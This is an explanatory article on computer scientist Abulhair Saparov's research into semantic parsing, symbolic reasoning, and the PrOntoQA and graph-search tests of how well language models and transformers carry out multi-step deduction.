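# Abulhair Saparov: career and research on reasoning in language models

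## Doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon: turning text into logic

Abulhair Saparov is a computer scientist who studies natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and especially reasoning. Saparov earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, did postdoctoral research at New York University and joined the computer science faculty at Purdue University in Indiana in fall 2024, according to Purdue's *14 New Faculty Members Join Purdue Computer Science* (2024).

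The thesis, "Towards General Natural Language Understanding With Probabilistic Worldbuilding", appears under 2022 in *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*. Purdue describes the degree as a PhD in computer science, but *A Probabilistic Generative Grammar for Semantic Parsing* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2016) gives both writers' address as the Machine Learning Department. That department is part of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, so Purdue probably means the broad field. Tom Mitchell co-wrote the main papers behind the thesis.

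### Logic, language and neural networks

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, with exact rules of inference. "Every cat is a mammal" becomes ∀x (cat(x) → mammal(x)), which means that for any x, if x is a cat, then x is a mammal. From this and the statement cat(felix), one can infer mammal(felix). The inference would still work if "cat" and "mammal" were nonsense words, because the rules depend only on the form of the statements.

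Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into its logical form, a formal expression of its meaning. Much of the difficulty comes from ambiguity. Saparov and Mitchell gave the example "She started the machine with the GPU" (a GPU is a kind of computer chip). The grammar allows the GPU to be either part of the machine or the tool she used to start it. Readers use their knowledge of computers to decide which is meant.

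Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, such as that Felix is a mammal because he is a cat. Induction generalises from cases, as when someone who has met many purring cats concludes that all cats purr. Abduction infers an explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it probably rained. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, but Saparov's thesis system relies mostly on abduction.

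The systems that dominate the field today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of them use a network design called the transformer. Nobody writes rules of inference into these networks, and any reasoning they do depends on billions of numerical weights that a person cannot read as statements. Many models generate a chain of thought, a series of readable reasoning steps before the answer, but nothing in the network forces each step to follow logically from the last. In a symbolic system, every step is explicit and a machine can check it, but someone has to supply the formal language and much of the grammar, and the system cannot parse a sentence outside that grammar.

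### Reading with background knowledge

Mitchell's group had been running a program called the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) since January 2010. It collected structured statements from the web, such as FoundedCompany(BillGates, Microsoft), which the group called beliefs. Mitchell's final report to the project's US military funders, *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), put the collection at about 120 million beliefs, up from 15 million when the grant began in 2012. Just under 4 million of the 120 million were high-confidence.

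NELL relied on repetition. If hundreds of web pages mention that Gates founded Microsoft, a shallow analysis of each is enough, because the evidence adds up. To interpret single sentences, where repetition can't help, the group built a second system, micro-NELL, which used NELL's stored beliefs to resolve ambiguities. A grammar by Saparov became one of micro-NELL's components, and this is Saparov's best-documented contribution to the project. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, also lists Saparov as one of 25 authors on the project's 2015 overview, "Never-Ending Learning", but a list that long gives little indication of what each person did.

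In the 2016 paper, Saparov and Mitchell set out the idea behind the grammar, that understanding language requires a large stock of prior beliefs about the subject. They pointed out that young children already have many beliefs about the world when they start to learn words. The parser therefore gave each possible meaning of a sentence a prior probability, assigned before taking the wording into account. A statement already among NELL's beliefs got a high probability. A new statement got a lower one if its parts were of the right type (a company, but not a river, can have a founder). A statement that broke the type rules got a still lower probability, but never zero, so the parser could still read something surprising.

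The parser handled little beyond simple sentences like "Horses eat hay." In tests on such sentences, it beat a leading parser of the time, and it ran with a knowledge base of millions of beliefs. A later revision of the paper is labeled an excerpt from chapter 4 of the thesis.

### The 2017 grammar

Saparov, Saraswat and Mitchell (2017) reused the title *A Probabilistic Generative Grammar for Semantic Parsing* for a paper on parsing harder language. Vijay Saraswat was then at IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights. Most semantic parsers learned to map a sentence directly to a logical form. This one modelled how meaning is turned into words, then inverted that model to parse sentences.

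The model first draws a logical form x from a prior, p(x). A grammar then builds a derivation tree t from the top down, choosing each rule with a probability that depends on x, until the leaves of the tree spell out a sentence y. To parse a sentence, the program applies Bayes' rule:

p(x, t | y) ∝ p(x) · p(t | x), for every tree t whose leaves spell out y

Any other tree gets probability zero. The first factor measures how plausible the meaning is before anyone speaks. The second measures how likely a speaker is to phrase that meaning this way. Bayes' rule also divides by p(y), but the parser can ignore this because it is the same for every candidate.

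A small example in the paper starts from the logical form plays_sport(agassi, tennis). The top rule splits a sentence into a noun and a verb phrase. It passes the first argument, agassi, to the noun and the rest, plays_sport( , tennis), to the verb phrase. The verb phrase then splits into a verb, which becomes "plays", and a noun, which becomes "tennis". Each rule therefore divides both the words and their meaning.

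The rule probabilities come from a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical model that shares evidence between related cases arranged in a tree. In the example, the choice of rule for the verb phrase can depend first on the predicate (plays_sport) and then on its second argument (tennis). If the training data contains few sentences about playing tennis, the estimate relies more on other sentences about playing sports, and then on verb phrases in general.

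The training data paired sentences with logical forms but included no trees. A sampling algorithm inferred the trees by repeatedly drawing a new one for one sentence given the current trees for all the others, and ten passes over the data were enough. The authors wrote the upper rules of the grammar by hand to suit English on any subject, and the program learned the vocabulary and the probabilities.

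There are far too many logical forms to try one at a time, so the parser works on whole sets of them. For each set, it computes an upper bound on the probability of any parse inside, expands the most promising set first, and divides a set only when its members start to differ in probability. The bound never rises during the search, so the first complete parse it returns is the most probable one. Many parsers use an approximate search, but this one's search is exact, so any mistake comes from the model.

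Saparov and colleagues tested the parser on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography (600 sentences for training, 280 for testing), and Jobs, a set of queries about job listings (500 and 140). They ran it with and without two aids: a handwritten lexicon of names (141 entries for GeoQuery, 180 for Jobs) and type-checking, which gives zero prior probability to any logical form that combines things of the wrong type. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the parser's outputs that were right) and recall (the share of all test sentences it parsed correctly).

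| Setup | GeoQuery F1 | Jobs F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 80.9 | 76.7 |
| Type-checking only | 83.2 | 79.5 |
| Lexicon only | 85.0 | 82.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 88.7 |

The 88.7 on Jobs was the best result to date, ahead of 87.4 for a 2005 parser by Luke Zettlemoyer and Michael Collins. The margin is small, since the two recall figures correspond to 114 and 111 correct parses out of 140. On GeoQuery, several earlier parsers scored higher, up to 90.9. The comparison is also rough, because the authors took the other parsers' scores from papers that may have used different lexicons and type systems.

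The type-checking rows are more directly relevant to the thesis about background knowledge. A hierarchy of 11 or 12 types is about the least world knowledge a prior could contain, and on top of the lexicon it added 2.2 points on GeoQuery and 5.9 on Jobs. The prior in these experiments was otherwise simple and mostly captured which predicates tend to follow which, so the scores don't show how well a prior built from a large knowledge base like NELL's would work.

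By then Mitchell's project was already turning toward deep neural networks. Its 2017 report to the funders described them as "particularly attractive" because of their results and because one network could learn many processing steps together. Saparov's thesis work instead moved further into symbolic methods.

### The Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model

The 2017 grammar used a prior over meanings that was fixed before parsing began. In *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, Saparov and Mitchell (2022) replaced it with one that the system builds as it reads. The paper appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* and shares its title with the thesis. Its Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model (PWM) is fully symbolic. It represents sentence meanings, acquired facts and steps of reasoning all in higher-order logic, a formal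 language that a person can read. Higher-order logic extends first-order logic so that statements can also range over sets and properties.

PWM is again a story about how sentences come to exist. At the start there is a theory T, a set of axioms that describes a world. Its prior, p(T), favours theories with few and simple axioms. For each sentence the model draws a proof π from those axioms, step by step under standard rules of deduction. The conclusion of the proof is a logical form x, and a grammar like the one from 2017 turns x into a sentence y. For a text of n sentences the joint probability is

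p(T) · p(π₁ | T) · p(y₁ | x₁) · … · p(πₙ | T) · p(yₙ | xₙ)

where each x is the conclusion of the matching proof. The program sees only the sentences. Reading a text means inferring the rest: what each sentence means, which axioms hold in the world it describes, and how the one follows from the other.

Saparov and Mitchell's implementation, PWL (Probabilistic Worldbuilding from Language), does this in two stages. The parser first proposes a short list of logical forms that fit the wording. For each candidate, the system then searches for axioms and a proof that would account for it, and it reranks the candidates by how well they fit the theory so far. This second stage is abduction, since the new axioms explain why the sentence is true. An exact search over all theories is infeasible, so PWL uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling. It proposes a small change to the theory or to a proof, then accepts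 or rejects the change at random, with odds that favour more probable theories.

Take an invented text of three sentences: "The Tavel is navigable. The Tavel is a river in Orland. Every river in Orland is navigable."

1. After the first sentence the theory is empty, so the cheapest explanation is a new axiom, navigable(tavel). Its proof is one step long.
2. The second sentence adds river(tavel) and in(tavel, orland).
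3. The third adds a general axiom, ∀x (river(x) ∧ in(x, orland) → navigable(x)).
4. The first axiom is now redundant, because navigable(tavel) follows from the others. The sampler can propose to delete it and to prove the first sentence from the remaining axioms. That makes the theory smaller, which raises p(T), and the proof longer, which lowers p(π₁ | T). If the gain outweighs the loss, the shorter theory is the more probable one.

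The system needs little extra machinery to answer questions. It converts "Is the Tavel navigable?" into a logical form and estimates the statement's probability under the theory it has built. It converts "Which rivers in Orland are navigable?" into an expression with a gap and looks for objects that make the expression true when they fill the gap. In both cases, anyone can inspect the proof.

PWL was tested on two sets of questions from domains it had not trained on. One set came from ProofWriter, an Allen Institute for AI dataset of short paragraphs that give facts and rules in template English, with statements to mark as true, false or unknown. PWL was tested on the part about electrical circuits and birds, which has 5,270 questions. The baselines were two neural systems built on the language model T5 and trained on other parts of ProofWriter. One produced the answer and the whole proof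 in a single pass and scored 92.0 per cent. The other derived one conclusion at a time, added it to the text and repeated the process, scoring 98.8 per cent.

PWL scored 100 per cent under intuitionistic logic and 93.4 per cent under classical logic. Intuitionistic logic drops the law that every statement is either true or false, so it proves fewer statements. ProofWriter generated its labels by chaining rules forward, which also proves fewer statements than classical logic does. PWL probably lost the 6.6 points because it proved statements labelled unknown, not because its deductions were faulty. The perfect score is still less impressive than it sounds, because template English is very easy to parse.

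Saparov and Mitchell made their own dataset, FictionalGeoQA, as a harder test of language. Each item pairs a description of an invented place's geography with a question about it. They wanted sentences closer to real prose than ProofWriter's, yet simple enough that the difficulty would lie in the reasoning, and they wanted shortcuts to fail. The invented names keep a neural model from answering from memorised facts. Saparov used invented names again in PrOntoQA, a test set built at New York University for language models.

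PWL answered 43.1 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 33.8 per cent for UnifiedQA, a neural question-answering system from 2020. PWL also beat the other baselines, which were symbolic pipelines that fed the output of a semantic parser, either the established Boxer or PWL's own, to an off-the-shelf theorem prover. The comparison with the pipelines that used PWL's own parser is the most informative, because it suggests that the gain comes from the abductive reasoning as well as from the grammar. However, PWL's developers also built the test, and PWL still failed on more than half of it. UnifiedQA is also a poor proxy for the LLMs that followed within a couple of years.

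Saparov and Mitchell presented the system as a proof of concept and a first step in a longer programme, and they acknowledged two obstacles. First, the grammar covers only a small part of English, and when a sentence falls outside it, the system has no logical form to reason about. Second, inference slows down as the theory grows, because every sentence that PWL reads can add axioms, and every axiom multiplies the proofs that the sampler might have to consider. PWL worked with theories the size of a paragraph, far smaller than NELL's collection of millions of beliefs.

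## Postdoctoral work at New York University: checking each step of a model's reasoning

Saparov was working at New York University (NYU) by September 2022. Purdue mentions the postdoc but doesn't date it, so the dates here come from papers. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) lists both authors at NYU's Center for Data Science and dates its main experiments to 9 to 11 September 2022. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) still lists Saparov at NYU in January 2024. Saparov moved to Purdue that fall, so the postdoc lasted at least sixteen months and probably closer to two years.

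Saparov's main collaborator there was He He. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes He He in its profile *He He* as an associate professor at NYU interested in how LLMs work and what risks they might bring. The two wrote the 2022 paper without other coauthors. The dblp page *Abulhair Saparov* lists four later papers by Saparov with He He as last author, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher. Two of them belong to other parts of Saparov's work. One proposes the persona hypothesis about truthfulness, and the other tests how well transformers search graphs.

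Saparov's earlier Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model had reasoned in logic. At NYU, he used logic to write questions for a neural network that reasoned in English, and to mark its answers. Both designs generate a proof from a small theory and use a grammar to turn the proof into sentences. A narrow grammar was much less of a handicap in the NYU work, because Saparov and He controlled the wording of the questions and could show the model what an answer should look like.

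### PrOntoQA

By 2022, researchers had shown that LLMs gave many more correct answers when the prompt included a few examples solved with a chain of thought. Saparov and He doubted that this proved much about reasoning. The usual test questions were about the real world, so a model might remember an answer from its training text. A question might also contain an accidental pattern that revealed the answer. They therefore built PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering), a test that let them mark the chain of thought as well as the answer.

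A program generates each question as follows:

1. It draws up an ontology, a small hierarchy of three to ten concepts, such as "every zumpus is a tumpus" and "every tumpus is a wumpus". Some concepts also have a property, such as being small.
2. It picks a concept at random, invents an individual of that kind, and walks up the hierarchy for a set number of steps. Each step applies the rule called modus ponens: from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), infer g(a).
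3. A simple grammar turns the ontology into a paragraph of English, and the proof into a true-or-false question, a model chain of thought and an answer.
4. The program inserts a decoy sentence. Without one, the best model got nearly every answer right, and it could have done so without any reasoning, by checking whether the property in the question appeared in the paragraph with or without "not".

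The LLM receives eight solved examples and one new question, and writes a chain of thought and an answer. A parser then uses the same grammar to translate each sentence of the chain back into logic, and a checker tests whether it follows from what came before. Any sentence the parser can't read counts as wrong.

In one question from the paper, Alex is a zumpus, and the model has to label the statement "Alex is hot" true or false. Given that zumpuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, impuses are dumpuses, and dumpuses are not hot, five applications of modus ponens lead to the answer "False". The question also contains true but irrelevant statements (impuses are brown, dumpuses are vumpuses) and the decoy statement that every yumpus is hot.

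Suppose that a chain of thought has got as far as "Alex is an impus". The checker would classify some possible next sentences like this:

| Next sentence | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alex is a dumpus. | Valid and useful | One use of modus ponens, on the way to the answer |
| Alex is brown. | Valid but misleading | It follows, but doesn't help to show whether Alex is hot |
| Alex is not hot. | Valid, with a step skipped | The chain never states that Alex is a dumpus |
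| Every impus is not hot. | Valid under broader rules | It merges two general statements, which takes more than modus ponens |
| Alex is a yumpus. | Invalid | Nothing in the paragraph supports it |

The strongest model in the study got the first four steps of this proof right and reached "Alex is a dumpus". It could then use either of two statements, that dumpuses are not hot or that they are vumpuses, and it used the second. It then reached numpuses, at the top of the hierarchy, where no further statement applied. Next it wrote that numpuses are jompuses, which the paragraph does not say, and worked back to zumpuses, where it had started. Its last step was that Alex is feisty, and it answered "True".

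### Sound steps, bad choices

Saparov and He tested OpenAI's original GPT-3 and five versions of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training on human feedback. They ran 48 experiments, most with 400 questions, varying the number of steps (one, three or five), the order of the sentences in the paragraph, and the type of ontology. Fictional ontologies used invented words, "true" ones used real concepts in their real relations, and "false" ones used real concepts in random relations, which could produce statements like "All mammals are cats."

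Only the newest model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It did well on questions that needed one or three steps. When questions needed five steps, used invented words and gave the sentences in the reverse of the order the proof needed, it produced a valid proof for 54.5 per cent of them. Saparov and He describe this as a fall to chance, which seems a little harsh, since random guessing would give the right answer half the time but would not produce a proof.

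The model did slightly worse with false ontologies than with fictional ones. It did much better with true ontologies, and going from three steps to five did not hurt its performance there. It could use what it already knew about animals to skip steps. This supports the worry that led to the use of invented words, because a test using only real concepts would have made the model look like a much stronger reasoner than it was.

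In the five-step fictional experiments, 93.2 per cent of the model's steps followed from earlier statements by modus ponens alone, and only 5.9 per cent were invalid. When a proof failed, the first error was usually a valid but misleading step, as with Alex. The model could make deductions but was bad at choosing which one to make. The word "greedy" in the title fits this behavior because the model took an available step without working out where it led. Smaller models more often went wrong by making an invalid step or skipping one, so planning became the main weakness only once the individual deductions were mostly sound.

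A model can get most steps right and still fail many proofs because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model took the right step nine times out of ten and never recovered from a mistake, it would finish only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of its five-step proofs. The real model sometimes recovered, but the longer it spent off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 questions of the hardest fictional type. They first used a version of self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought (40 in this case) and picks the line of reasoning with the most support. This raised the share of valid proofs from 54.5 to 56 per cent. In the failures they inspected, the model had given the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so a more thorough search for probable text would not have helped. They also showed the model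 solved examples of depth-first search, in which the chain follows one branch and, on reaching a dead end, goes back to try another. With these examples, 55 per cent of proofs were valid. Neither result differs significantly from 54.5 per cent, but with 100 questions the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

Across the 48 experiments, the share of correct answers followed the share of correct proofs fairly closely when the checker allowed skipped steps and broader rules, but much less closely when it required every step in full. A correct answer was therefore a reasonable sign of sound reasoning on these questions, though only because the decoy sentences had removed the easy shortcut.

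These scores, including the 54.5 per cent, are no guide to what a current model would score. The best model in the study dates from 2022, and developers have since trained reasoning models specifically to write long chains of thought. A long chain gives a model room to try a branch, abandon it and try another, which text-davinci-002 failed to learn from examples. The distinction between making a valid step and choosing a useful one is still relevant, and Saparov returned to it in later work.

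### Beyond modus ponens and familiar examples

Saparov and He acknowledged that the 2022 paper tested only one rule of deduction, proofs of at most five steps, and very simple sentences. The eight solved examples also made the task easier, because they came from the same generator, with the same settings, as the question that followed. A model facing a five-step problem had just seen eight five-step solutions, which makes it hard to tell a general ability to deduce from an ability to continue a pattern.

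The sequel, "Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples", appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning the test examples differ systematically from those the model was trained on or shown. Saparov is the first of seven authors and He He the last, according to dblp. All six of Saparov's co-authors later worked on the graph search experiments too.

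Saparov also studied how easily changes to a prompt disrupt a model's reasoning. In *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, Zheng and Saparov (2023) altered questions that take several steps of reasoning, for example by adding typos or replacing words with synonyms. Synonyms were among the more harmful changes. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that the model works with the meaning of the text, because a synonym largely preserves the meaning. The models became more robust when a larger share of the solved examples in the prompt contained similar alterations.

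*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), another paper with He He, applied the logic of PrOntoQA to cause and effect. An LLM that correctly states that smoking causes cancer may only be repeating its training text, so the researchers trained models further on synthetic statements about the order of events, their location, and what would have happened otherwise. They then tested which causal relations the models inferred. The models tended to infer that X causes Y because the text mentioned X first. When the researchers randomised the order of mention, the models still inferred causation from X happening earlier, a mistake known as the post hoc fallacy. The models correctly inferred the absence of a causal relation from facts about time and place, but had trouble using the counterfactual statements.

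### Word problems with Opedal and Sachan

In 2023 Saparov began to publish with Andreas Opedal and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich on school arithmetic word problems. *World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) is based on MathWorld, a formal notation that represents a problem as a graph. The nodes record who has how much of what, and the edges show how the amounts are related (by a transfer, a rate, a comparison, or parts making up a whole). If Will has 83 dollars, spends 47 on a game and wants to know how many 4-dollar toys he can still buy, the graph contains a transfer and then a rate, and a program can read off the equations 83 − 47 = 36 and 36 / 4 = 9. Hired annotators wrote such graphs for 1,019 existing problems, and the researchers used them to generate questions about the middle of a story as well as its end. When GPT-3 got the final answer right,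 it answered only 64 per cent of the intermediate questions correctly. The researchers concede that the stilted wording of the generated questions may explain part of the gap, but GPT-3 often seems to have reached the answer without fully understanding the story.

The 2024 study of cognitive biases compared LLMs with children. Children find a problem harder if its wording suggests the wrong operation. For example, "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" suggests addition, but finding Bob's total from Alice's takes subtraction. They also find comparisons harder than transfers ("Alice gave 3 apples to Bob"), even when the arithmetic is identical, and they find 22 − 3 harder than 5 − 3 because it involves borrowing from the tens column. Opedal and colleagues generated new problems that isolated each of these effects and gave them to versions of LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral. The models showed the first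 two biases but not the third, so they resembled children in understanding the text and planning a solution, but not in doing the arithmetic. An LLM used in place of a pupil, for instance to try out teaching materials, would therefore make only some of a pupil's mistakes.

The collaboration continued after the move to Purdue, which is Saparov's affiliation on the next two papers. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) returned to the question of whether models can solve problems more complex than those they have seen. It uses a program that generates word problems with proofs of any chosen depth or width. Accuracy fell as the proofs grew deeper or wider, and it fell most for nonlinear proofs, in which a single step has to combine two or more earlier results. A year later, *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models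 avoid unnecessary inferences. It compares the proof that a model writes in English with the shortest proof, which the researchers find by running a logic program (a set of facts and rules from which a computer derives conclusions). PrOntoQA had recorded misleading steps mainly to explain wrong answers. On the newer measure, a detour like the one through vumpuses would count against a model even if it ended with the right answer. Saparov is listed sixth of eight authors but is one of three contact authors, which suggests a larger part in the paper than the author order does.

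### Are invented puzzles a fair test?

In everyday reasoning, people draw on background knowledge, tolerate vague language and often settle for a probable conclusion. PrOntoQA deliberately excludes all of this. A model could fail its questions about made-up categories such as wumpuses and still reason well about a lease or a medical history. It could also do well on PrOntoQA after enough practice with similar questions and be no better at anything else.

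Saparov and He replied partly by questioning what a score on realistic questions would mean. If the content is familiar, a model could answer correctly from memory, and the results with true ontologies show how much difference familiarity makes. They also pointed out that PrOntoQA demands only a small part of what mathematics demands. A mathematical proof offers far more possible next steps at each point, so a model that goes wrong when choosing among two or three should have more trouble there. This argument applies only to failures, since a high score on the easy case would show little about the hard one, and Saparov and He don't claim otherwise. The argument also doesn't fully answer the point about familiar subjects, where background knowledge can make up for weak planning. They were concerned with new situations, in which a model has no such knowledge.

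Avoiding contamination was a more practical reason for using newly generated problems in the bias study and MathGAP, both written with Opedal. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores on them become hard to interpret. PrOntoQA's questions have been public since 2022 and could have this problem by now, but its generator is also public, so anyone can produce a new set.

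MathWorld took its 1,019 problems from existing collections instead of generating synthetic questions. The results for GPT-3 still pointed to shortcuts, so the suspicion of shortcuts doesn't rest only on questions with invented words. But without synthetic questions, people had to write every graph by hand. In a check on 125 problems, two annotators' graphs matched in every detail for only 61, although the overall structure matched for 107. Opedal and colleagues left out GSM8K, a larger and harder collection of school math problems widely used to test LLMs, because the annotators could not label its longer problems reliably.

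## Faculty work at Purdue: how far ahead transformers can search

Saparov joined Purdue's computer science department as an assistant professor in fall 2024. *Reasoning Capabilities and Limitations of Large-scale Natural Language Understanding Models*, Saparov's project page at the university's information security center, divides the research into two questions. The first is how well current models reason and which basic shortcomings explain their mistakes. The second is which limits would remain however much data and computing power a model had, and whether a different kind of training could remove them or they are inherent in the transformer design. *Can/Will LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Saparov, 2025), a talk at Purdue that November, took up the second question. Saparov wrote in the abstract that the answer would help people understand the risks of future LLMs.

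Saparov's co-authors at Purdue, who appear to be students, are Jimson Huang, Maxwell Nickell, Ruowang Zhang, Yunxin Sun and Amit Roy. Revanth Rameshkumar and Fei Xia of the University of Washington worked with Huang, Sun and Saparov on a study of reasoning models.

### Lookahead

The PrOntoQA experiments had suggested that models make sound deductions but are bad at choosing which ones to make. To study that choice separately, Saparov and colleagues reduced reasoning to search in a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. Each node is a statement, such as "Alex is a cat", and each arrow is a rule, such as "if Alex is a cat, then Alex is a mammal". A proof is a path from the given statement to the goal, and the model has to name the next node on that path.

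*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five arrows: 5→3, 5→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3. The start is node 5 and the goal is node 6.

1. One step from node 5 leads to nodes 3 and 4. Neither is the goal, so either could be the right choice.
2. A further step leads from 3 to 6 and from 4 to 1. The goal lies behind node 3, so the right move is to 3.

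This is a breadth-first search, which advances along all branches at the same pace. The lookahead of a problem is the number of such steps needed from the starting point to tell which next step leads to the goal, and here it is 2. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, expressed it as a formula:

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

P is the path to the goal, and the Sᵢ are the paths that leave the start in other directions. Lookahead can therefore be much smaller than the distance to the goal. If every wrong branch soon ends, a short search can rule them all out. In a single chain of a thousand nodes, the lookahead is 1 because there is only one way to go.

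A chain of thought lets a model recover from a wrong choice. But to pick the right branch the first time, the model has to search in a single pass through the network, without writing out intermediate steps. Weakness in this implicit reasoning therefore leads to wrong choices.

### Teaching small transformers to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* appeared in December 2024 and at the ICLR conference in 2025. Much of the work dates from Saparov's time at New York University, and He He is again the last author. The researchers wanted to know whether LLMs search badly because they lack suitable training data, are too small, or are limited by the transformer design. They trained small transformers from scratch on computer-generated graphs, which gave them as much training data as they wanted.

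Ordinary random graphs were poor training data because their lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. The researchers wrote a generator for "balanced" data, in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. They trained six-layer networks on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes. The network trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5. The one trained on balanced data was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph, so a transformer can learn to search. However, when the balanced data stopped at a lookahead of 12, the network could solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

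To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues altered their attention weights one at a time. These weights control how much information passes between positions in the input. The researchers identified the weights that affected the answer and the parts of the input each one depended on. The results fitted a procedure they call path-merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. At each layer, it merges this set with the set stored for a node at the first set's edge.

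In the chain 1→2→3→4→5, for example, node 1's set might at first extend one arrow, to node 2, and node 2's set one arrow, to node 3. Merging the two sets extends node 1's reach to node 3, two arrows away. In the same layer, node 3's reach has grown to node 5, so the next merge gives node 1 a reach of four arrows. The network does this for all nodes at once. Since the reach can double at every layer, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the lookahead. The trained networks had layers to spare, so they often merged smaller sets than they could have. This may be why training on lookaheads up to 12 didn't carry over to much larger ones.

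The researchers kept the network at eight layers and trained 14 copies, with different random starting weights, for each graph size. The share of copies that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The researchers then fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network, but found no clear relation between its size and the amount of training it needed.

Having the model write out its steps did not solve the problem either. In one experiment it wrote out a depth-first search, and in another it repeatedly selected a visited node and then named an unvisited neighbour. Three layers were enough for depth-first search at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned depth-first search from fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so the total did not fall.

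These networks were tiny and had no pretraining, so the experiments are better evidence of what a transformer can learn from scratch through ordinary training than of what a pretrained LLM can learn. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues left open whether much larger models would succeed and whether curriculum learning, which moves from easy examples to hard ones, would help.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, examined their claim alongside a more pessimistic one about next-token prediction itself. Other researchers had based the pessimistic claim on GPT-style models doing no better than chance on path-star graphs. In this task, several arms of equal length radiate from a start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Frydenlund made the task learnable with small changes, such as hiding some earlier tokens during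 training or mixing arms of different lengths.

Frydenlund argues that a model needs to practise on smaller versions of the problem. In the original task, only the first node of the arm requires a search. During training the model sees each correct node before it predicts the next, so it can find the rest by following one arrow at a time, and nearly all the training goes into learning to do that. The balanced data included smaller problems because its graphs had many shapes and lengths. This would explain why Saparov's team succeeded where others had failed.

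Frydenlund's own methods also stopped working as the graphs grew, which supports the finding about scale. But Frydenlund warned against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, because the nodes in these graphs have no meaning and the model has to reconstruct every path from a shuffled list of arrows. That difficulty may be much smaller in ordinary text. The shape of the graph matters too. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) found that transformers could learn which nodes are connected in simple grids, where larger models did better, but had trouble with graphs made of many separate chains.

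### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

By 2025, reasoning models seemed to have little trouble with graph problems. On the hard part of NLGraph, a 2023 test, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 96 per cent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, which lack the extra training in reasoning, did so 75 and 79 per cent of the time.

Rameshkumar and colleagues showed that even the hard part of NLGraph requires very little search. Its graphs are random, and the average path length in a random graph is about

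(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + ½

where N is the number of nodes, p is the probability of a link between any two of them, and γ is about 0.577. The hard graphs have at least 26 nodes and a p of at least 0.3, which gives an average of at most 1.8 steps. Lookahead can't exceed the length of the path, so the average lookahead is also below 2.

Their replacement, the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), has 2,220 problems. Lookahead ranges from 2 to 800, and the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, with ten graphs for each combination. Another set contains single chains up to 1,536 steps long. Each graph appears in two forms. In one, the model is given a list of arrows and must write out the whole path. In the other, the arrows are written as English rules with invented words ("If someone is cetgu, they are imuack"), and the model only has to give the next step of the proof.

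The researchers tested R1, V3, o3-mini and GPT-4o, and ran the more expensive o3 on a small part of the data. On the lists of arrows, the accuracy of the reasoning models dropped abruptly at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, then fell to zero. The drop came at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 solved 10 per cent of the problems with two branches and none of the others. On the English proofs, accuracy dropped at much smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32. It often settled near 50 per cent with two branches and 25 per cent with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

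R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, and they tended to write less as the lookahead increased, so running out of room to write doesn't explain these results. A critic had raised that objection to an earlier study of reasoning models on puzzles. The researchers also read 20 transcripts in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked an arrow it needed partway along, and in 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. After that, it usually followed the wrong branch correctly to its end.

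Search is probably only part of the difficulty, though. Accuracy also fell on very long single chains, which require no search, and it became nearly perfect when a chain's arrows were listed in the order of travel. Finding the right line in a long, shuffled list also seems to be hard, and the list gets longer as the lookahead grows.

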